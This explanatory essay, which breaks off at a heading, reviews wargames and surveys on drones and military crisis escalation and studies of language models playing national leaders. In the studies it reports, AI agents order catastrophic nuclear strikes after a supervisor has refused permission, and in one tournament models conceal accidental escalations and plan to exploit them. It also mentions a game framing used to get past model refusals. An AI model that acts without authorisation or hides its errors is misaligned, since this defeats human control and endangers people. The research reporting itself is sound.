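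Such rules can't stop a government that wants an incident, either. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and Shugart doubts that any agreement would have prevented this. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies did reduce the number and severity of collisions, though it didn't end them. Shugart's exercise adds expert support for trying something similar with uncrewed systems. It is much weaker evidence that machine speed causes escalation, because it assumed the danger and compared ways to reduce it.

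### Twenty-six dead and nobody to blame

In a newer set of exercises, the difficulty was working out whether any government was behind the machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. The 50 participants played in groups of 14, 13, 12 and 11. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only in the last group did everyone have government experience.

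Each exercise lasted two hours. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The organisers did not tell them who was responsible. In a second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

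In the first turn, participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with this.

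A wrong guess could therefore lead to deliberate escalation against a country that had done nothing. Waiting for better evidence would reduce that risk, but the participants also worried about further attacks, and Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty made them favour more aggressive responses. Laird's argument about fear of a sudden strike follows the same logic. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. All four groups also said dealing with a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China, and participants suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing in advance.

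The four runs are better evidence than a single game because each group had different members, so the result does not depend on one set of personalities. They were still not a comparative wargame, because the organisers made small changes to the scenario along the way and never told some groups at the outset who the attacker was to see whether those groups behaved more calmly. The organisers also chose to withhold the attacker's identity, so the exercises can't show how often a real government would be this uncertain. They are useful for showing how much depended on that identity, since the same attack could lead to a confrontation with China or an alliance with it.

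### When machines might steady a crisis

Delegating control to a machine does not have to make a crisis less stable. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any vessel within a set distance. If the weapons work reliably and the approaching fleet knows it, both sides know exactly what will trigger an attack, and no frightened or angry officer can make that less certain. Sacks considers this more stable than a blockade whose weapons are unpredictable or whose warning fails to get through. In the RAND game, neither condition held for the one-ship blockade, because the Americans did not understand what China's AI was trying to do. Experiments on automated nuclear threats have examined whether committing to an automatic response makes an opponent back down.

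The pressure to strike first also depends on whether a government expects its forces to survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, accepts that speed and machine error could be dangerous but argues that the effect of AI depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country whose submarines would survive can wait for better information, however fast the other side's machines are. Laird's argument about pre-emption is therefore more worrying for countries that doubt their forces would survive.

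*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the nearest thing to a controlled test, a set of crisis games from early 2023 that worked as a randomised trial. The researchers varied the level of AI capability in the scenario and observed no difference in the players' strategies. That counts against the idea that people become more aggressive simply because AI is present. But the games measured the strategies people chose, so they would probably have missed an exchange of fire that machines began on their own.

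## The view that AI models themselves lean towards escalation

The CSIS games tested how people behave when AI is part of the scenario. In other studies, language models play the national leaders. If the models tend to choose force, more time or clearer information may not prevent escalation, because they would be escalating deliberately.

### Eight countries run by one model

In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues measured how language models behave as military planners, which earlier work had only described. The models they tested are now several generations old. Their eight invented countries were named after colours and had goals and histories loosely based on those of real states. Some wanted to overturn the international order and others to preserve it. The researchers told each model in its prompt that its actions would have real consequences, and never mentioned a simulation.

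Every simulated day, a country could take up to three actions, ranging from a trade agreement to a nuclear attack, and send as many messages as it liked. Each action changed figures such as military capacity or political stability by a fixed amount. GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of consequences, whichever model was playing the countries.

A country's escalation score for a day is the sum of the severity points for its actions that day. The table shows the runs that began without a conflict. The scores are daily averages per country, and the counts cover all eight countries over the 14 days.

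| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

Every model had an escalation score above zero after the first day, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks in any of the three opening situations. Average scores ended higher than they began, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10 to 26. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted the jumps. All the models also built up their armed forces, even though they could have chosen to disarm.

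Nuclear use was rare among the ordinary chatbots, making up about one in 500 of GPT-3.5's actions. In one case GPT-3.5, playing Red, ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any of the opening situations.

GPT-4's average score was twice Llama-2-Chat's, although GPT-4 committed no violence in these runs and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. The score adds up actions, and the published counts imply that GPT-4 took roughly 760 per run, compared with 250 for Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4's many small provocations therefore added more to its score than rare nuclear strikes added to Llama-2-Chat's. The action counts are more informative than the score about the risk of nuclear war.

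GPT-4-Base had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About one in 14 of its actions was nuclear, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues do not regard it as typical of the models that companies release, but they included it partly because other researchers had shown that safety training is easy to undo. The gap between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 suggests that training can reduce a tendency to escalate.

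### A nuclear strike without permission

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested twelve later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most took the catastrophic action under study, at rates ranging from 13% to 99% of runs.

This study had a quite different design, in which a single model acted as an agent with a task and had no rival model to play against. In one war scenario the agent had to make its country dominant, and in the other it had to resist an invasion. Two other scenarios were set in a biology laboratory. Each model played each scenario 100 times, for up to 30 rounds. The agent had the authority to order the catastrophic action, but its instructions encouraged it to ask a supervisor first if it was unsure. The supervisor always refused. A second model described how events were going, and the program made the news bad three times out of four.

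Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took the catastrophic action in the war scenarios. Nearly all the other models took it more often to resist an invasion than to gain dominance. Some asked permission, were refused and took it anyway. Among the older kind of chatbot, models that reasoned better took the catastrophic action less often. This was not true of o1 and similar models, which reason at length before answering and took the action at unusually high rates.

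Xu and colleagues deliberately gave the agents bad news, so that an agent could not complete its task without doing serious harm. The range of 13% to 99% therefore describes models under heavy pressure, and is little evidence of how often they would turn to nuclear weapons in a milder crisis. The disobedience is more worrying for a government, because it suggests that agents would not always follow a rule requiring a superior's approval. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this study and the one by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that military AI could escalate conflicts.

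### Two leaders and a ladder without numbers

Neither study let two different models learn how the other behaved over a long crisis. Payne did this in a tournament, published in February 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

The two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha, which is always the aggressor, has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but only 16 army divisions to Beta's 140. The briefings describe Alpha's president as cautious and anxious not to look weak, and Beta's premier as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

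Payne wrote seven scenarios. Three have no deadline. In one of these, allies will defect if their leader backs down, and in the other two, a rising power challenges a declining one. The other four end after a set number of turns: a race for rare minerals (15 turns), a standoff over a strategic territory (12), a plot to overthrow the player's government (20), and a crisis in which intelligence reports warn of an imminent nuclear attack (15). Nine games had no deadline but were capped at 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines.

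Players compete for territory, which stands for any kind of strategic advantage. A side wins outright if it gets five points ahead, and otherwise the side ahead at the end wins. On each turn, territory moves towards the side that took the more forceful action, in proportion to how much more forceful it was, so the rules reward escalation. Fighting also reduces both sides' forces. If both use tactical nuclear weapons, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces in a turn, and in an all-out nuclear exchange each loses 70%.

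The 30 options consist of eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions, and ten nuclear ones. Payne gives each a value between −95 and 1,000. Without these values, the models had to work out from the wording which of two options was more severe. Four values matter most for the results:

- 125: announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration
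- 450: a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
- 850: targeting major cities and demanding surrender
- 1,000: a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres

Both players choose at the same time, so each must guess the other's next move. Each sees a record of the opponent's last five announcements and actions. A serious deception, in which the opponent took nuclear action well beyond what it had announced, stays in the record for longer and fades by about 15% a turn.

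### Turn 19 of a losing game

In the scenario about a threatened government, GPT-5.2 was playing against Gemini and was behind on territory in a game that would end on turn 20. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional offensive.

Each turn starts with a reflection, in which the models assess the situation, the opponent's credibility, and their own ability to predict its actions. Gemini observed that GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had said it would. The models then forecast what the opponent will do. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, while GPT-5.2 predicted that Gemini would expand its use of nuclear weapons.

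The public signal and the action come last, and the opponent sees neither until the turn ends. The model also has to explain how its action fits its forecast. GPT-5.2 announced an Expanded Nuclear Campaign, a series of tactical strikes with a value of 725, and this time it followed through. In its explanation, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

The program then revealed both actions and worked out the changes in territory and forces. It also drew a random accident for GPT-5.2, which raised its action by three rungs to 1,000. GPT-5.2 had now launched a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities instead of a limited campaign. The game ended there, and GPT-5.2 won.

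### Which figure is 95%

King's College London's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models repeatedly deployed tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations. Threatening a nuclear strike is very different from detonating a weapon, but Payne gives the same figure for both, 95% of games (20 out of 21).

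In the first sense, 95% is the share of games in which both sides reached at least 125, the level of nuclear signalling. At least one side did so in every game. In the second sense, it is the share of games in which at least one side reached 450 or more. Payne calls this tactical use, but the category also includes the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count as nuclear use without any weapon going off.

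The possible error is small. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made one of these high-level threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three came from separate games without a nuclear strike, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21.

That does not mean every model used them in nearly every game. The next table gives Payne's results for each model across its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

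| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude threatened cities more often than the other models did but never attacked one. In its reasoning, it treated the threat as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons. Payne concludes that the models are reluctant to cross a line, which they draw at all-out nuclear war. Governments since 1945 have drawn it at any use of a nuclear weapon. The models mostly discussed tactical strikes as another way to apply pressure, although GPT-5.2 kept trying to limit its targets.

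### No concessions

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was about to lose. The concessions range from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which the models picked 45 times (6.9% of choices).

Payne describes this as a refusal to accommodate or withdraw. That is a little too strong, because returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions is a withdrawal for an aggressor. The models sometimes backed down, but they never gave up anything they had held at the start. More often, they de-escalated by fighting on at a lower level.

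Threats rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27%. Payne writes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes both opponents who escalated and opponents who carried on at the same level, so the figures do not confirm this. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the result mainly shows how its rivals treated a player whose threats they had learned to discount.

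Stronger action did not work any better. In the 28 cases where a player chose an action at 450 or above and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated in only four (14%), though the paper elsewhere gives the rate as 18%. To judge the effect of the threats and strikes, one would also want to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened or attacked them.

### Deadlines turned the results around

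In games between different models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games, but with a deadline it won two and lost four. GPT-5.2 did better with a deadline, winning six of eight games compared with none of its four open-ended games. Gemini lost most of its games in both conditions.

GPT-5.2 won because it escalated far more. Its median peak rose from 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between the levels for a threat against cities and a final warning. It reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a race for minerals, it wrote that it was behind and had no more turns in which to recover. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous, but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and ordered a tactical nuclear strike. Claude, which had predicted a conventional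 attack, lost the game.

In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. A leader facing a coup, for example, has reasons to take risks besides the deadline. But the other two models faced the same kinds of scenario and changed little. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. With deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost the restraint that had set it apart and became about as aggressive as the other two.

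When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Someone testing the model for a role in a crisis would have called it safe if they had seen only that game. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the stakes were very high, but he has no access to the details of its training.

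### Accidents that only go up

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's. It had chosen 725 in the game described above and 950, a final warning before a strategic strike, in the other, but the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but states clearly in the main text that it did not.

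The accident rule applies to any action of 125 or above. The chance of an accident is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moves the action up by one to three rungs. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The table of results by model includes levels that players reached only by accident. Accidents account for all of GPT-5.2's 14% in the bottom row and may have inflated some of the other figures too.

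The models' responses to accidents are more revealing because the program did not force them. It prompted the affected player to consider telling the other side that the escalation was unintended, but across 46 turns with accidents, no model told its opponent this. Some planned to take advantage of the mistake. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. The opponents took the accidents as evidence of hostile intent. In a real crisis, admitting a mistake quickly is one of the few ways to keep an accident from growing into a war.

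### What Payne thinks the games are for

Payne (2026) calls the results sobering in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay on the study. He mainly sees the games as a way to study crises. Models can play thousands of games that would be too slow or expensive to run with people, though researchers would first need to establish where the models reason like people and where they do not. He does not present the tournament as a forecast of what a government's AI would do with nuclear weapons, and he writes in the paper that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

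The games can also cast doubt on theories of deterrence. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. This result conflicts with the common idea that a crisis is more stable when both sides believe each other's threats. Payne also found that GPT-5.2's larger nuclear arsenal gave it no advantage in open-ended games, because its opponents did not expect it to use those weapons.

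Payne's last reason is that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and he expects it to move into tasks such as assessing the risk of escalation. The differences between the three models suggest that a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets. He grants that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and he wants later studies to check whether the patterns persist as the models change.

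### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models. Two studies from August 2026 include some later models, but neither repeats Payne's game.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision about whether to launch a nuclear strike. The model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest over a resource, after nine fixed rounds. Launching destroys the opponent and wins the game, and the opponent cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked about a nuclear strike directly. The table shows how often six of the models launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each figure.

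| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other three models, from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, launched in at least 83% of runs in every situation. Launching was always the winning move, so high rates are not surprising when Alpha was losing. The high rates in the last column are harder to justify, because Alpha was about to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation but did so in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing, a shift similar to GPT-5.2's under Payne's deadlines.

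The language of the prompt also affected how often some models launched. When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included moral consequences that the prompt had left out.

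*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose nuclear use much less often. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 crisis scenarios with real nuclear-armed states in the leading role. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, advised the state by choosing among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. This agrees with Payne's finding that models threaten much more readily than they carry out their worst threats.

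The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect the states' real doctrines. Answers also often changed when a question was repeated. The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A tournament of 21 games can do little to average out variation of that size.

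All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. In Payne's tournament, whether it escalated depended largely on whether the game had a deadline. Knowing which model a government uses is therefore not enough to predict how far that model would escalate.

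## Whether milder reprisals outweigh more frequent incidents

Officers in Lin-Greenberg's study retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crew. This restraint would make crises safer if drones only replaced crewed aircraft on the same flights and rivals fired at both equally often. But governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and rivals may shoot at a drone when they would let a crewed aircraft leave. The total number of reprisals could then rise even if each loss were less likely to bring one.

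Iran and Pakistan showed all of these tendencies in 2017. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown reconnaissance over Pakistan, but it had rarely sent them across the border. Once it had built a fleet of drones, it made several incursions in a single year. In June, Pakistani fighters shot down one of the drones, though Pakistan had avoided shooting down crewed Iranian aircraft that crossed the border. Iran made no public comment. Lin-Greenberg uses the case as an example of restraint, which it is, but there might have been no incident at all with crewed aircraft.

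*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains the general worry in terms of bargaining. War takes lives and money, so two governments in a dispute usually have a range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. Nuclear weapons widen that range by making war far more destructive. Drones reduce the losses from fighting, which leaves fewer settlements that both sides would prefer to war.

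In a February 2026 talk, Lin-Greenberg called this effect moral hazard and said it leads to more frequent conflicts that are generally less intense. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more frequent the conflicts become.

### Three questions about a disputed territory

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a survey experiment that CNAS ran in 2016. The survey covered each step from sending an aircraft to retaliating for its loss. Respondents were told to imagine that their country or a close ally was in an important territorial dispute. Half read about drones throughout, and the other half read about crewed aircraft.

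People first said whether they approved of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance that the other side would shoot them down. They then considered the reverse case, in which the other country sent aircraft and their own military proposed shooting them down. In the last question, the rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft, and their military wanted to shoot down the next military plane the rival flew into the territory, crewed or not.

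CNAS recruited 656 experts by email, on the web and through social media. Of these, 48% had served in the military and 46% had worked with drones. It also recruited 259 members of the American public and 263 of the Indian public through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news item from an American association for military communications, reports that almost 70% of respondents would send drones, compared with 38% who would send crewed aircraft. Respondents were also more willing to shoot down an intruding drone (71%) than an intruding crewed aircraft (58%). If they lost a drone, 23% would retaliate, compared with 67% if they lost a crewed aircraft.

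AFCEA does not say which sample these figures come from, but they are almost certainly the experts' answers. CNAS gives different figures for the American public. It also reports that Indian respondents were much more willing than either of the other groups to retaliate for a drone, so an average of all three groups would probably be higher than 23%.

### How many extra flights would cancel the restraint

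If these shares were probabilities, the chance of a drone flight leading to a reprisal would be 0.71 × 0.23 = 0.16, where 0.71 is the chance that the rival shot the drone down and 0.23 is the chance that the drone's owner then retaliated. For a crewed flight, the chance would be 0.58 × 0.67 = 0.39. Drones would therefore have to fly about 2.4 times as often as crewed aircraft to produce as many reprisals.

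The experts were about 1.8 times as willing to send drones as crewed aircraft (70% against 38%). If the number of flights rose by the same factor, drones would still produce roughly a quarter fewer reprisals than crewed aircraft, so the milder reprisals would outweigh the more frequent incidents.

The result differs for other respondents. The table shows the same calculation for the American public in the CNAS survey and for the 78 officers in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation. For the officers, retaliation means a show of force or an airstrike, and the figure for crewed aircraft covers cases in which the pilot died.

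| Respondents | Would shoot down (drone / crewed) | Would retaliate (drone / crewed) | Reprisals per flight (drone / crewed) | Drone flights per crewed flight to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, probably the experts | 71% / 58% | 23% / 67% | 0.16 / 0.39 | 2.4 |
| CNAS, American public | 72% / 45% | 23% / 64% | 0.17 / 0.29 | 1.7 |
| Lin-Greenberg, officers | 51% / 10% | 37% / 81% | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.4 |

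The American public retaliated about as readily as the experts but was far more reluctant to send pilots. About 52% would send drones and only about 10% crewed aircraft, a fivefold difference that is well above the break-even of 1.7. On these figures, drones would produce about three times as many reprisals as crewed aircraft. (CNAS writes that support dropped "by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, but it also calls the 27-point gap on shooting down aircraft much smaller than this drop, so it must mean "to 10 percent".)

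Based on the officers' answers, drones would lead to more retaliation than crewed aircraft even if they flew no more often. The officers showed considerable restraint after a loss, but they were five times as likely to shoot down a drone as a crewed jet. Counting only airstrikes as retaliation lowers the figures to 0.11 for drones and 0.06 for crewed aircraft.

The results probably differ mainly because the two studies offered different choices. CNAS asked people whether they approved or disapproved of shooting the aircraft down. Lin-Greenberg also let the officers choose to do nothing, intercept the intruder with fighters or fire warning shots. For a crewed jet, 82% of the officers thought the United States should go no further than interception, compared with 36% for a drone. Real air forces can also intercept intruders, so the CNAS question probably makes crewed aircraft seem more likely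 to draw fire than they are.

These figures are shares of people who approve of an action, not estimates of how often governments would take it. The officers' row also depends on a few answers. Only four of 39 officers would have shot down the crewed jet, and if five more had said they would, the two products would be about equal. The row also combines two different situations. In one, the intruder was an attack aircraft approaching a base, and in the other, the officers lost an unarmed spy plane in international airspace.

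Multiplying the shares also assumes that one side's decision to fire is independent of how the other side will react. A government may hold its fire when it expects retaliation, so that most of the aircraft it does shoot down belong to countries that won't retaliate. Or the most hostile pairs of countries may be quick both to shoot and to retaliate, which would make reprisals more common than the product suggests. The number of flights also depends on how many drones a country owns and what it wants them to do, not just on its willingness to send one.

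### Turkey shoots and tiered responses

In another round of Lin-Greenberg's wargame, the seven teams had to decide whether to fire on an attack aircraft from Katunia that had entered the ally's airspace and would reach the base used by American forces in 30 minutes. It had made low passes over military posts and was not answering the radio. Three teams faced a crewed Su-25 jet and four faced a CH-4 drone. All the teams had American and allied fighters, Patriot missiles and anti-aircraft guns.

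All three teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was defecting, was lost, or had a broken radio. They sent fighters to identify the jet and escort it out. If it refused to leave, one team would keep escorting it and fire only if it posed a direct threat, for example by flying over a populated area. The other two would fire warning shots. If those failed, one would shoot the jet down only if it was carrying weapons, and the other would leave it to the Patriot batteries.

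The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack than those facing the jet. One put its missiles and guns on alert, planned to fire if the drone approached a town or a military installation, and joked about a "turkey shoot". The other three sent fighters first. One of them would warn Katunia's government before firing. Another would shoot if the drone was armed and otherwise leave the decision to the ally. The third would try to escort the drone back to the border and then have the ally's guns shoot it down. No drone team planned warning shots, and only one discussed the risk of escalation, which every jet team did.

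The difference is smaller than in the retaliation round, because every team was prepared to shoot in some circumstances. Teams mainly gave the drone fewer chances to leave, partly because, as a fighter pilot pointed out, warning shots would have little effect with nobody aboard to see them. The order of play is less of a problem here, since both groups included some teams that had already been through the shootdown and some that had not.

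The players' explanations fit Lin-Greenberg's theory that people fire at drones because they expect the owner to do little about the loss. After the game, a player who had faced the jet called shooting down a drone a "non-escalation". NATO countries have recently made a similar distinction. According to MIT News, they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. But when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

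### Would governments really fly more?

In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, the 78 officers considered an attack on a rival's chemical weapons plant using special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. All of them read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the American force. Only 8% would launch it with special forces and 31% with the bomber, but 63% would with the drone. This is the most direct evidence that drones lead military planners to approve missions they would otherwise reject.

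The results for civilians are harder to interpret. Among 303 members of the American public, the type of force made no significant difference to the decision to launch an attack. Lin-Greenberg suspected that this yes-or-no decision was unrealistic for ordinary citizens, so he asked a separate group of 1,609 whether they approved of the plan, and also varied its chance of success. The table shows the share who approved.

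| Force used | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Using drones raised approval in both columns, but the chance of success mattered more. People preferred a crewed mission that was likely to succeed over a drone mission that was likely to fail.

CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) also suggests that low-risk force has limited appeal when there is little to gain. In its November 2015 survey, 2,148 Americans could choose a drone strike, a crewed strike, either or neither. When aircrews faced serious danger, 58% chose drones, compared with 23% when the enemy could not threaten them. But when the target had little value for national security, respondents tended to reject both kinds of strike. CNAS estimates that a preference for drones may raise approval of air strikes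 by only 10–15%.

These experiments concern attacks, but many incidents in a crisis begin with surveillance or a show of presence. For example, China routinely flies drones near islands in the East China Sea to challenge Japan's claim to them (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). A government needs little public support for such flights, and voters may never hear of them.

The wargame also had a surveillance round, in which teams had to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp from the ally's side of the border. Six of the seven teams sent only a Predator drone, and the other sent a Predator and a crewed plane together. Because every team had to fly something, the result shows drones replacing crews but not how many extra missions drones would encourage. One player did suggest using the Predator as "bait to test adversary reactions", a mission that a commander would be unlikely to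 give a crew.

### After the first loss

Lin-Greenberg's games and the CNAS survey both measured responses to a single loss, so they don't show whether a country that loses a drone every week would get used to it or run out of patience.

The Indian respondents give some reason to expect that more frequent incidents would outweigh milder reprisals. They were more willing to retaliate for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference in their readiness to shoot. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made them more willing to respond to even a small use of force. If so, restraint may be weakest between countries that clash often, which is also where drones are most likely to meet. However, the survey did not test this explanation, and Indians recruited online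 may not resemble the officials who would make these decisions.

Across the CNAS samples, people with military service were more likely than others to favour retaliation for a lost drone, but not for a lost crewed aircraft. They seem to have treated the attack itself as hostile even when nobody died.

The type of drone may matter as much as the number lost. Lin-Greenberg's respondents lost only unarmed drones, and his wargame teams considered theirs expendable. One officer said that for an "extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike, despite the high risk of escalation. Losing a secret or very expensive drone could therefore prompt a response closer to the one for losing a crew, even if no one died.

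The side that shoots the drone down may also be the one that escalates. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* describes how Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace in 2018 and then attacked 12 targets in Syria that it linked to the drone. The strike force included crewed aircraft, one of which crashed in Israel at the end of the mission. The break-even calculation leaves out this kind of escalation because it counts only reprisals by the drone's owner.

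The case for restraint would be weakest for large drone fleets. On the experts' figures, one crewed flight has a 39% chance of leading to a reprisal. If the risk stays the same for each drone flight, three drone flights have a 41% chance of leading to at least one reprisal, and ten have an 83% chance. A country with hundreds of cheap drones could exceed the risk of one crewed flight in a day, so restraint after each loss would keep the overall risk down only if the country also limited how many drones it sent.

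## Whether automating a threat makes the other side back down

Sending a drone instead of a crew lowers the stakes of a clash. A government could also use automation to raise them, by putting its nuclear weapons under automatic control and announcing it, hoping the other side will back down.

The reasoning goes back to Schelling. Suppose Russia invades a NATO member and threatens a nuclear attack if the alliance fights back. NATO has good reason to doubt the threat, because it could destroy Russia in return. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that past nuclear threats achieved more than self-defence, because targets did not believe them. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can't swerve, so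 the other driver has to. A computer programmed to launch could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, since it would launch whatever the consequences. Players in RAND's East Asia game followed similar reasoning when they changed the autonomy settings of their forces to show resolve.

Schelling also described a less drastic method, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, two mountain climbers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because both would die. But if the climber making the demand moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it.

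### A doomsday machine that nobody announced

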